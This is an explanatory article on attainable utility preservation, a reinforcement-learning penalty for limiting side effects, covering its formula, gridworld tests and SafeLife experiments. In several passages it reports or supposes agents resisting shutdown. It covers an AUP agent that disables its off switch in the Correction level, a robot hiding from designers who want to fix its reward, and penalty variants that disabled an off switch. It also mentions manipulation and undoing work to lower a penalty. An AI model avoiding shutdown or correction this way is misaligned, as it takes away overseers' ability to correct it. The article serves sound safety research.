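# Learned Features as Auxiliary Goals in Attainable Utility Penalties

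## What an attainable utility penalty measures

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting side effects in reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. Designers can usually write down a reward for the job they want done, but they cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. AUP subtracts from the job's reward a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals that it has not been given. Alexander Turner developed the method with several co-authors while he was a graduate student at Oregon State University. The first experiments used tiny grid-shaped worlds, with random numbers for the other goals. Later experiments used far larger worlds, with goals built on features that a neural network had learned from the agent's observations. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking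 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers both.

### States, actions and values

In this example, a robot moves boxes around a factory. A *state* is a full description of the factory at one moment, including where the robot and the boxes are and whether the paint drum is upright. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, such as moving one square, and the factory enters a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each step. The designers might choose an R that rewards delivering boxes and doesn't depend on the paint drum.

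Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step from now on therefore adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). The *optimal value* of a state is the largest expected discounted total reward the robot could collect from there. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also call this quantity the *attainable utility* of the reward function at that state. It doesn't depend on what the robot actually goes on to do. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), gives the attainable utility if the robot first takes action a in state s. One action, the *no-op*, is to do nothing for a step.

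### The penalty

With those pieces the AUP reward is short to write:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/|𝓡|) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

R is the primary reward, which measures performance on the task. 𝓡 is the auxiliary set, a finite set of other reward functions, and |𝓡| is its size. Each auxiliary reward Rᵢ has its own Q-function Qᵢ. The sum adds up the absolute differences between each Qᵢ's value for the action and its value for doing nothing, and dividing by |𝓡| gives the average. The weight λ sets how much this average counts relative to the primary reward. The definition uses optimal Q-functions, but in practice learned estimates replace them.

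Suppose the robot is in an aisle with a box to deliver, and γ is 0.9. The auxiliary set holds two rewards. One gives 1 for every step at the paint booth, which works only while a certain drum stands upright, and the other gives 1 for every step at the charger. The booth is two moves away and the charger three. If the robot first waits a step, it can be at the booth from step 3 onward, for a discounted return of 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29, or at the charger from step 4, for a return of 6.56. To continue the delivery, it can drive through the drum or take a detour. Both moves bring it one square closer to the charger. The detour takes it one square further from the booth, while driving through the drum permanently disables the booth. The primary reward is 1 for driving through and 0.8 for the slower detour.

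| Action | Q, paint booth | Q, charger | Average absolute change | R | R_AUP at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 7.29 | 6.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 6.56 | 7.29 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Drive through the drum | 0 | 7.29 | 4.01 | 1 | 0.60 |

On the primary reward alone, driving through scores higher than the detour. At λ = 0.1 the detour scores higher, although neither reward function explicitly penalizes spilling paint. If we treat this as a single decision, the order flips at a λ of about 0.06. Above a λ of roughly 1.1, even the detour scores below zero, so the robot does best to stand still.

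The vertical bars in the formula mean that a gain is penalized as much as an equal loss, so the detour is penalized for bringing the charger nearer. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the case of shutdown to justify penalizing gains, even though nobody minds a robot that becomes better at the correct task. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off to repair its reward. Doing nothing leads to shutdown, and a robot that is off can achieve very little. Hiding from the designers raises its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes a separate comparison with a similar result. Variants that penalized only decreases disabled an off switch, while variants that penalized any difference left it alone. It also notes that penalizing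 increases can hinder changes people would welcome.

The comparison with the no-op restarts at every step from the robot's current state. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalize the robot for changes it didn't cause, such as the hands of a clock moving. Comparing with a world in which the robot had never acted would give it an incentive to undo its own work. Turner and his co-authors give the example of a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal, which can save the vase, collect the reward, and then throw the vase away to bring the penalty back down. Restarting the comparison at each step removes that incentive but creates another problem. On AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, the host Daniel Filan put to Turner an example from work by Victoria Krakovna, in which a robot opens the front door to leave and the wind will wreck the inside of the house unless the robot closes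 the door again. Once the door is open, doing nothing would let the wind wreck the house, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Turner replied that he had no clean fix.

Filan also asked whose ability the penalty measures. When a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters is the owner's, but every Q in the formula belongs to the robot. Turner's answer was partly practical, since a robot's possible actions are known and a human's are very hard to write down. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, there is a limit to how much they can lose. That seems right, but the method then depends on people staying in control of the robot, which the penalty only partly encourages. Turner said in the same interview that the penalty does little to prevent manipulation except where manipulation is a way to gain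 power.

### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues first tested the penalty in five small levels where the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's route. In Correction, the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps. In Offset, a vase sits on a conveyor belt. In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should let it arrive. The agent receives a visible reward of 1 for finishing the task and a hidden deduction of 2 for causing the level's side effect.

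The auxiliary rewards contained no information about any of this. For each one, the experimenters drew a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random for every state in the level. They used 30 such rewards by default, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agent learned the Q-functions in tables, with one entry for each pair of state and action, over 6,000 short episodes.

An ordinary learner without the penalty pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person. The AUP agent that learned purely from experience did neither and reached the best outcome in every level except Correction, where it disabled the switch. It failed there because the penalty compares acting with waiting for only one step, and waiting one step barely hurts an auxiliary goal if the agent can disable the switch on the next. For a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 per step while the agent is on, the 2019 paper gives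 a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the default discount. A version with a perfect model of the level could compare "act, then wait" with "wait throughout" over nine steps, and it passed all five levels. The formula above uses the one-step comparison, so that version's success in Correction does not carry over to it.

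The factory example helps explain why the choice of γ mattered. Each extra step on the way to a goal reduces the goal's value by a fraction 1 − γ, which is 10 percent at γ = 0.9 and 0.4 percent at γ = 0.996. A broken drum removes all of the booth goal's value at either setting. The penalties for ordinary movement and real damage are therefore closer in size when γ is low, and the experiments did show a heavy penalty on movement at low γ. Performance in Options peaked near 0.996 and fell again closer to 1, because the Q-functions took more experience to learn.

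Agents with λ above 1 never ended the episode by reaching the goal. This threshold comes from the 2019 version of the penalty, which divided the summed changes in auxiliary value by the summed auxiliary values of doing nothing. Ending the episode sets every auxiliary value to zero, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. The later formula takes a plain average instead, so λ values from the gridworlds can't be compared directly with those from the later experiments.

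Surprisingly, the method needed only five random goals, including in Options, which Turner and colleagues took as a sign that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Options had significantly more states than the other levels, and according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post about the same experiments, its results worsened most when the number of auxiliary goals was reduced. It was therefore unclear whether larger worlds would need many more goals. The levels were tiny (Correction had about 19 states), and each contained one possible side effect. They are better evidence about the design of the penalty, where removing elements one at a time caused failures in particular levels, than about how an agent would perform in a world with many possible side effects.

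### The sense in which this is power

Why should random numbers protect a crate? Turner's explanation runs through power, in the ordinary sense of being able to get things done. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures the ability to achieve one goal, so they average it over a probability distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

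POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the optimal value of state s for reward R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent cannot control, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can instead choose between staying forever and moving permanently to a second state, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, so the choice adds 1/6.

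The AUP penalty is closely related to POWER. The average of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute value of the average change, and for uniformly random rewards the average change in Q is, up to a constant, the change in POWER. The expected penalty is therefore at least proportional to how much power the action gains or loses compared with doing nothing, and it can be larger. In the factory, the detour lowers one auxiliary value by 0.73 and raises the other by 0.73, so the robot's power averaged over these two goals does not change, but the penalty is 0.73. Driving through the drum lowers average value by 3.28 and incurs a penalty of 4.01. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes the penalty as driven mainly by changes in power and secondarily by small shifts in many values at once. With five or thirty sampled goals, the penalty is an estimate of the expectation, and the lower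 bound, which holds for the average over the whole distribution, is not guaranteed to hold for a particular small sample.

Both POWER and the penalty depend on the chosen rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that a reward distribution concentrated entirely on the dead end would give the dead end the highest POWER of any state. Similarly, if the paint booth is removed from the factory's auxiliary set, leaving only the charger, driving through the drum and making the detour carry the same penalty, 0.73. Driving through then scores higher again at every λ low enough for the robot to move at all, even though it still breaks the drum and reduces the robot's ability to paint by just as much.

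Someone therefore has to choose the space of auxiliary goals. Filan raised this issue on AXRP, using a gas as an example. People care about its temperature and pressure and hardly at all about the position of each molecule, so rewards over molecules would seem to measure the wrong abilities. Turner thought neither description was quite right and auxiliary goals should have roughly the form of a useful objective, which divides the world into objects and features.

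### From states to features

The need to learn the Q-functions has the same effect. For their larger experiments, Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a set of game levels built on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. They estimate that the gridworlds have dozens of states and SafeLife has billions.

Learning from a random reward for each state becomes infeasible at that size. The difficulty is usually measured by *sample complexity*. For Q-functions kept in tables, *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) defines this as the number of samples needed to bring the estimate within a chosen error of the true value for every state and action. Correction has 19 states and five actions, so each auxiliary goal needs a table of 95 entries. A SafeLife agent has nine actions, so a billion states would require nine billion entries.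 The agents in the main experiments trained for about five million steps, so they could have visited at most half a percent of a billion states.

A neural network used in place of the table usually gets around this by applying what it has learned about one state to similar ones. It can't do that when rewards are drawn separately for each state, because one state's reward gives no information about its neighbour's, and any state in the level could be the best. Turner et al. give this as a reason for changing the method but report no SafeLife run with such rewards, so the size of the failure is inferred, though the inference is safe.

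To fix this, they defined the auxiliary reward over something much smaller than the set of states. An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an observation into a short list of numbers, called *latent features*, and Z is the number of features. In SafeLife, an observation is a window of 25 by 25 cells around the agent. Two observations with the same features earn the same auxiliary reward, however many cells differ between them, so experience with one helps predict the value of the other. In the main SafeLife experiments, Z was 1, and the single feature came from the encoder of a continuous Bernoulli variational autoencoder (CB-VAE), a network trained to compress observations and reconstruct them.

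## How a learned encoder is turned into an auxiliary goal

Turner and colleagues turned a latent feature, which is a number, into a goal by using it as a reward and training a separate agent to maximize that reward. They needed only this agent's Q-function, which they used to compute the penalty for the agent doing the actual task. Building the penalty normally took the first 1.1 million of a run's five million steps.

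The task agent plays on a grid that wraps around at the edges. According to the *SafeLife* documentation, it has nine actions: it can move in four directions, create or destroy a living cell next to it in four directions, or do nothing (the no-op). In *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), the agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area and one point for each red cell it removes. The levels also contain green patterns, which the agent can easily wreck along the way. The task reward does not depend on them, and the benchmark measures side effects by the damage to them.

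### Collecting and shrinking the frames

The agent first acted uniformly at random for 100,000 steps while the program stored its observations. With the default eight levels, this gave 12,500 frames per level. This stage used no reward. Since four of the nine actions are moves and four create or destroy a cell, the frames mostly show the agent moving around and making small changes next to itself. Reviewers of the paper by Turner and colleagues asked how more or less exploration would affect the resulting reward, and one doubted that a long period of random action would be practical in realistic settings. The first question is still open because the published sweeps varied λ, the number of levels and the number of features, but not the number of random steps.

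Each frame was a game screen of 350 by 350 pixels with three colour channels, or 367,500 numbers. Turner and colleagues shrank it by average pooling, which replaces each block of neighbouring pixels with their average, and converted the colours to a single brightness value. They don't give the block size. If one block covered one cell of the game, the encoder would receive 625 numbers.

They also don't say how much of the level the screen showed, but its width of 350 pixels suggests that it showed the agent's window of 25 by 25 cells, drawn at 14 pixels per cell. A whole benchmark level is 26 by 26 cells, and 350 isn't divisible by 26. In a level of that size, the window would leave out only 51 of the 676 cells, so nearly everything the agent does would be on screen. In a larger world, an effect outside the window would not reach the encoder unless the agent later came near it. SafeLife also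 centres the observation on the agent. If the rendered screen did the same, a single move shifted the whole picture by one cell, and the encoder's output could change even when nothing else in the level had.

The policy that performed the task took SafeLife's internal representation of the game as input, while the auxiliary networks took the small grey screens. The policy could therefore respond to distinctions that were lost in the screens. For example, two colours of equal brightness look identical in grey. Turner and colleagues don't report whether any of SafeLife's cell types became indistinguishable in this way. Rendering the screens also took extra time. A run with the penalty took eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six for an ordinary run.

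### Training the autoencoder

The encoder trains together with a second network, the decoder, which tries to rebuild the picture from the encoder's output. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each feature a mean μ and a spread σ. Training draws a value z from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder has to work from z. For a picture x and a single feature, the loss is

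loss(x) = −E[log p(x | z)] + ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. p(x | z) is the probability density that the decoder's prediction assigns to the real picture, so the term is low when the prediction is good. The second is the prior term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this picture lies from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but an encoder that outputs these values for every picture conveys nothing about any of them. If the encoder outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the prior term is 3.81. Minimizing the loss therefore favours putting information into z only where this lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the prior term. When Z is 1, a single number has to represent the entire screen.

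The words "continuous Bernoulli" refer to how the reconstruction loss scores each pixel. A common choice is the Bernoulli formula pˣ(1 − p)¹⁻ˣ, where x is the pixel's true brightness and p is the decoder's output. For pixels that are either black or white this is a proper probability. For shades of grey it isn't, because the formula's total over all brightnesses between 0 and 1 falls short of 1. The total is 0.5 when p is 0.5, and about 0.36 when p is 0.9. Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem and John Cunningham, whose 2019 paper on the subject called this a pervasive error, corrected it with a normalizing factor:

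p(x) = C(p) · pˣ(1 − p)¹⁻ˣ, where C(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2p − 1), and C(½) = 2

The factor grows as p approaches 0 or 1, so the correction changes which output is best. For a pixel whose brightness is always 0.67, the uncorrected formula is highest at p = 0.67, and the corrected one at about p = 0.90. Average pooling produces many intermediate greys, so the correction is relevant to these pictures. We don't know whether it affects the eventual penalty, because Turner and colleagues report no comparison with the ordinary formula.

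Their encoder had six hidden layers, narrowing from 512 units to 128, and they trained it on batches of 64 frames. The paper's description of the procedure gives 100 epochs (full passes through the frames), or roughly 156,000 updates, but its list of settings gives 50 epochs, or roughly 78,000 updates. After training, they used the encoder without the decoder.

### From features to a reward

With one feature, the auxiliary reward is simply the encoder's output:

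R₁(s) = E(s)

Here E(s) is the encoder's output for the screen the agent observes in state s. Turner and colleagues don't say whether this output is the mean μ or a sample from the distribution. In principle the choice doesn't affect the Q-function, which averages over randomness, but using samples would make the Q-function noisier to learn.

Nobody chose what this number, z, represents. It might rise with the number of living cells on screen, or track some mixture of brightness and position that has no simple name. Its sign is also arbitrary, because the loss stays the same if the encoder and decoder both reverse it. Whether the auxiliary agent learns to increase or decrease the feature is therefore a matter of chance.

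With several features, the reward needs a rule for combining them. For each auxiliary reward, Turner and colleagues drew a list of Z readout weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and took the weighted sum:

Rᵢ(s) = wᵢ · E(s) = wᵢ₁E₁(s) + … + wᵢ_Z E_Z(s)

For example, if the features are 0.5, −1.0, 0.2 and 0.3 and the weights are 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the reward is 0.61. The weights stay fixed once drawn. They are never negative, and this excludes some goals that the same features could express. The appendix describes drawing a weight even when Z is 1, but the main text describes using the encoder's output directly. A weight of 0.5 would halve every auxiliary reward and therefore the penalty, which is equivalent to halving λ.

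The scale of the auxiliary reward affects the penalty in SafeLife, but it didn't in the gridworlds. The division in the 2019 penalty cancelled the scale out, while under SafeLife's plain average, doubling the encoder's output doubles the penalty. Keeping the division would have been awkward because latent features can be negative, so the total in the denominator could be close to zero or below it. Without the division, the same λ can give a stronger or weaker penalty depending on the encoder. The prior term keeps the scale roughly under control by encouraging each feature to center on 0 with a spread of about 1.

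The number of features also affects the scale. If the features were independent and each really had a spread of 1, a random readout of Z features would have a typical spread of √(Z/3). For 64 features that is about 4.6, compared with 1 for a single feature used directly, so the penalty could be several times stronger at the same λ. The actual ratio may well be smaller, because trained encoders need not use all their features, but an experiment that changes Z while holding λ fixed may also change the strength of the penalty.

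### Learning what the agent could attain

The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-function for the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions somewhat more likely. PPO normally learns a value for each state along with the policy, but they changed it to learn a value for each action because the penalty has to compare an action with the no-op. During this phase the agent ignored the SafeLife task and tried only to obtain high encoder outputs.

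PPO estimates the value of its current policy, which is not quite the optimal value. The "attainable" utility in these experiments is therefore closer to what an agent attains after a million steps of training. The task agent could destroy a way to reach high reward that the auxiliary agent never discovered, and the estimate would not change.

Each additional auxiliary reward needs another million steps. Thirty goals, the default in the gridworlds, would have taken thirty million steps before work on the task began. The main experiments used only one goal, which took one million.

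The auxiliary network was frozen after this phase. Freezing it keeps the task agent's reward stable, apart from the planned increase in λ. It also prevents further training from correcting the network's estimates when the task agent reaches situations unlike those the auxiliary agent encountered.

### Training the task agent

A new PPO agent trained on R_AUP for the remaining 3.9 million steps. At each step, the agent chose an action, the frozen network estimated values for that action and for the no-op, and the program subtracted λ times the absolute difference between the two values from the task reward. Because the network computes both values from the current observation, the agent doesn't have to try the no-op, and no simulator has to play out the two futures.

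The procedure as a whole is short:

```
collect 100,000 frames by acting uniformly at random
shrink the frames and convert them to grey
train a CB-VAE on the frames; keep its encoder E

for each auxiliary reward i:
    if Z = 1:   R_i(s) = E(s)
    otherwise:  draw w_i uniformly from (0,1)^Z
                R_i(s) = w_i · E(s)
    train Q_i on R_i with PPO for 1,000,000 steps
    freeze Q_i

for 3,900,000 steps, with λ rising steadily from 0.001 to 0.1:
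    choose action a in state s; receive task reward R
    penalty = λ · average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|
    update the task policy with PPO on R − penalty
```

Turner and colleagues raised λ, the weight on the penalty, gradually so that the agent could learn the task first. They explain that if the penalty is too strong at the outset, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The paper is inconsistent here too. In the appendix, λ rises from 0.001 to a default of 0.1, but one version of the main text gives the default final value as 0.01. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to check the code to resolve this tenfold difference.

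Two of the four tasks used a different training schedule. In append-still, where the agent adds living cells to a level crowded with green patterns, every agent trained for an extra million steps. Append-spawn also has spawners, cells that keep producing new yellow cells at random. Agents for that task started on easier levels without spawners, so the encoder and the auxiliary network trained on both kinds of level, and the task agent trained for two million steps on the easier levels, then 1.9 million on the harder ones.

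The procedure does not depend on the rules of SafeLife, beyond needing a no-op action and observations that an encoder can compress. *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a GitHub project by udeepam, adapts it to Procgen, OpenAI's collection of video games with automatically generated levels. One script trains and saves the auxiliary Q-function, and a second trains the task agent with it. The project page reports no results, so it shows only that someone has implemented the method for other games.

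### The size of the penalty

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, and the highest encoder output the agent can keep up is 0.5. If it does nothing now, it can have 0.5 at every step from the next one onward. Some other action, such as breaking up a pattern that can't be rebuilt, would permanently cap the output at 0.2. The reward for the current screen is the same in both cases and cancels. SafeLife uses γ = 0.97, so the difference between the two Q-values is

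0.97 × (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.97) = 0.97 × 0.3 / 0.03 = 9.7

At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.97. The agent incurs it once, because on the next step the output is capped at 0.2 whether the agent acts or waits, so there is no difference left to penalize.

The same calculation gives quite different penalties when the loss is temporary or delayed:

| Best encoder output after the action | Difference in Q | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
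|---|---|---|
| 0.2 permanently | 9.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 for ten steps, then 0.5 again | 2.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 for one step, then 0.5 again | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 for fifty steps, then 0.2 permanently | 2.12 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 permanently | 9.70 | 0.97 |

A permanent loss is penalized about 33 times as heavily as a loss lasting one step, because 1/(1 − 0.97) is about 33. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the auxiliary values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) times the range of the reward. This bound keeps the penalty small for quickly reversible moves, but it doesn't guarantee a large penalty for every irreversible change, since a change can be permanent and still have no effect on the encoder's output.

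The fourth row matters in SafeLife because a disturbed pattern may take many steps to fall apart or spread. A delay of fifty steps removes 78 percent of the penalty at γ = 0.97, but would remove only 18 percent at the gridworld setting of 0.996. Wainwright and Eckersley had chosen 0.97 to help agents learn the SafeLife task. An agent loses its points if its completed work comes undone, and with a high discount factor the expected gains and losses tended to cancel, which made exploration difficult. With a low discount factor, agents got stuck protecting their immediate points. Turner and colleagues used the same 0.97 for the auxiliary rewards, so a setting chosen for the task also determines how heavily the penalty discounts delayed effects.

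A penalty of 0.97 almost cancels the reward for removing one red cell, but it is less than a third of the three points for filling a blue one. If an agent could fill one more blue cell only by causing the permanent damage in the first row, it would still gain about two points. With a final λ of 0.01, the penalty for that damage would be less than a tenth of a point.

If γ is set to 0, the penalty is zero. The auxiliary reward depends on the current state, which is the same whichever action the agent is about to take, and later rewards don't count, so Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, no-op) both equal Rᵢ(s). The penalty therefore measures how much an action changes the auxiliary reward the agent could collect later, not how much it changes the screen. An action can incur no penalty even if it transforms the screen, as long as the agent could still collect just as much auxiliary reward afterwards. The penalty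 can be large for an action that barely alters the screen if it stops the agent from collecting some of that reward.

All these figures assume exact Q-values. In the example, the no-op has a value of about 16.7 if the current output is also 0.5, so a 1 percent error is 0.17, more than half the true difference for a one-step loss. Such errors don't reliably cancel, because the penalty takes absolute values. When an action makes no real difference, any mismatch between its estimate and the no-op's adds a positive penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn the difference between an action and the no-op directly, without learning the full value of each. That should help, because the penalty uses only the difference, which is usually much smaller than the values.

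### A random projection in place of the encoder

To see how much the encoder contributed, Turner and colleagues also tried AUP_proj, a variant without one. It shrinks the screen in the same way, then gives each remaining pixel a random weight between 0 and 1 that stays fixed throughout the run. The auxiliary reward is the weighted sum of the pixels. Because there is no autoencoder to train, AUP_proj skips the 100,000 random steps and starts learning its auxiliary Q-function immediately. The rest of the procedure is the same.

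Screens that are similar pixel by pixel still earn similar rewards under the random weights, so a network can learn the Q-function. But the weights are unrelated to how SafeLife's patterns vary, whereas the autoencoder learns to capture variation that helps rebuild many pixels at once. The weights are also all positive, so much of the reward is the overall brightness of the screen.

AUP_proj did worse than the version with the encoder, and Turner and colleagues cautiously suggest that the encoder provides more structure than a random projection. But a sum over hundreds of pixels also has a very different scale from a single latent feature, and nothing in the penalty corrects for that. The listed λ for AUP_proj is 0.001, a hundredth of the final value listed for the encoder version. Some such adjustment was probably necessary, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the performance gap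 comes from the features and how much from the strength of the penalty.

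## What the SafeLife experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty on four SafeLife tasks. On every task, agents trained with the penalty did less damage than agents trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. The reduction ranged from about a quarter to almost three quarters. Task reward rose on two tasks, stayed about level on one and fell on one.

### How SafeLife scores damage

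The levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, with some additions by Wainwright and Eckersley. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours (diagonals count) comes to life. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and all other cells stay as they are. A square block of four living cells is stable because each cell has three living neighbours. If one cell is removed, it comes back at the next step for the same reason. But a living cell placed directly beside the block gives two of the block's cells a fourth neighbour, which kills them. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives an example in which the agent places a single living cell next to a green pattern. A few steps later, four of the level's seven green cells are gone.

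The agent can also do damage without placing or removing anything. No cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, which stops newly placed cells from dying at once. Walking past a changing pattern therefore freezes part of it and alters how it develops. Levels can contain walls, crates that the agent can push, and trees, which are cells that never die. An exit opens once the agent has done enough of its task, and an episode ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 1,000 steps.

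Wainwright and Eckersley's side effect score compares the green cells the agent leaves behind with the green cells in a copy of the level where it never acted. The program runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds a green cell. This averaging keeps the score from depending on the moment at which a pattern happens to be caught. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two records, also known as the Wasserstein distance. This is the lowest total cost of turning one arrangement into the other by moving cells, where moving one cell costs

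cost(d) = tanh(d/5)

and d is the number of squares moved horizontally plus the number moved vertically. Moving a cell one square costs 0.20 and moving it five squares costs 0.76. A missing or surplus cell costs 1. If a block of four disappears, the score is 4, which fits Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb that each disturbed pattern adds about 4 points. If the block merely ended up one square to the side, the score would be 0.76. Extra green cells count as damage too. A newborn cell takes the colour of most of its living neighbours, so a careless agent can make green patterns spread.

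None of the agents with an AUP penalty received this score during training. The score's baseline is an episode in which the agent does nothing, while the penalty compares each action with waiting for one step. A low score is therefore evidence about the penalty, because the penalty's definition doesn't guarantee one.

### The tasks and the agents

Three of the four tasks (append-still-easy, append-still and append-spawn) reward the agent for filling blue squares. The fourth, prune-still-easy, rewards it for removing red cells. Append-still-easy has fewer green cells in the way than append-still. Only append-spawn has spawners, which produce yellow cells at random, so nothing in the other three tasks changes unless the agent changes it.

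Turner and colleagues compared five ways of training:

- PPO maximized the task reward alone.
- DQN (deep Q-network) also maximized the task reward alone, with a different algorithm that learns the values of actions directly.
- AUP used the penalty with one feature from the learned encoder.
- AUP_proj used the penalty with random pixel weights in place of the encoder.
- Naive subtracted roughly the number of cells that differed from the start of the level. Wainwright and Eckersley had introduced this simple penalty with SafeLife, and Turner and colleagues used the weight that had worked best for them.

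Each agent trained on a fixed set of eight randomly generated levels, because PPO seemed unable to learn levels one at a time. Each task had four such sets. Turner and colleagues used five random seeds on three of the sets and three seeds on the fourth, for 18 runs of each method on each task (15 for DQN, which skipped the fourth set). They tuned the settings only on append-still-easy, then kept them for the other three tasks. The append-still-easy result therefore probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, and the other results are better evidence of how it performs without task-specific tuning.

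### Results on the four tasks

The table compares the methods at the end of training, which was after six million steps for append-still and five million for the rest.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP_proj | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Side effects like DQN's, reward like Naive's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
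| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About equal | Like PPO on both | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than AUP on both | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | 52% of PPO's side effects, reward like AUP's | Usually no reward at all |

Naive did as well as AUP or better on side effects in the three still tasks. Turner and colleagues point out that this mostly follows from how Naive's penalty is defined. If nothing changes by itself, a count of changed cells is nearly the same as the side effect score. But Naive earns less reward, because the count treats every change alike. Naive is penalized as much for pushing aside a crate that it could push back later as for a change that no one can undo, whereas AUP's penalty for a reversible move is small. AUP's advantage over Naive in the still tasks was therefore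 that it got more of the task done.

Append-spawn separates the two methods much more clearly. The yellow cells keep changing whatever the agent does, and Naive penalized the agent for those changes too. The Naive agent mostly wandered and earned nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley had already seen the same penalty fail in levels with spawners, where an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns. The AUP penalty can in principle ignore such changes because they happen whether the agent acts or waits. In append-spawn, AUP earned 11 percent more reward than PPO and finished its episodes in about two thirds of the time.

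Part of that reduction might reflect shorter episodes, since Burden and colleagues found that longer episodes tended to have more side effects in their tests of PPO and DQN agents. In append-spawn, AUP did about 58 percent as much damage per step as PPO, so on this rough measure the shorter episodes don't explain the whole reduction. In append-still, AUP's episodes were longer, averaging about 780 steps against 472 for PPO. Its damage per step there was only about 38 percent of PPO's, compared with the 63 percent per episode in the table, though it also worked more slowly and earned less reward.

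AUP did worst on side effects in prune-still-easy, and Turner and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the red cells sit among the green ones, so an agent can hardly do the task without working right next to the patterns it should leave alone.

The results for AUP_proj are harder to interpret, partly because the paper contradicts itself. It first says that DQN and AUP_proj both did extremely poorly on append-spawn, but a few sentences later it reports that AUP_proj matched AUP on reward and removed 48 percent of PPO's side effects. The paper's discussion also says AUP_proj worked well on this task, so the first statement is probably a mistake. If so, a reward made of random pixel weights substantially reduced side effects on append-spawn, the most chaotic task, but had little or no such benefit on prune-still-easy. Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP works, to varying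 extents, for a wide range of uninformative rewards, but the evidence for a wide range is fairly thin because it covers only two kinds of reward, one of which did well on only one task.

### What changed with the settings

Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on append-still-easy, using three sets of levels and five seeds for each setting. They tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 latent features, each with 8, 16, 32 or an unlimited number of levels. With unlimited levels, every episode used a new level. Separately, they tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards, and final values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 for λ, the weight on the penalty.

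Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but for each number of levels even the worst version of AUP scored better than PPO. With a single feature, reward fell as levels were added. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number can't represent so many different levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn. Their first submission had attributed the decline to PPO generalizing poorly, but one reviewer was not convinced, because PPO without the penalty showed no comparable decline. The newer explanation is still a guess, although it fits the finding that with unlimited levels, 16 features greatly reduced side effects without lowering reward.

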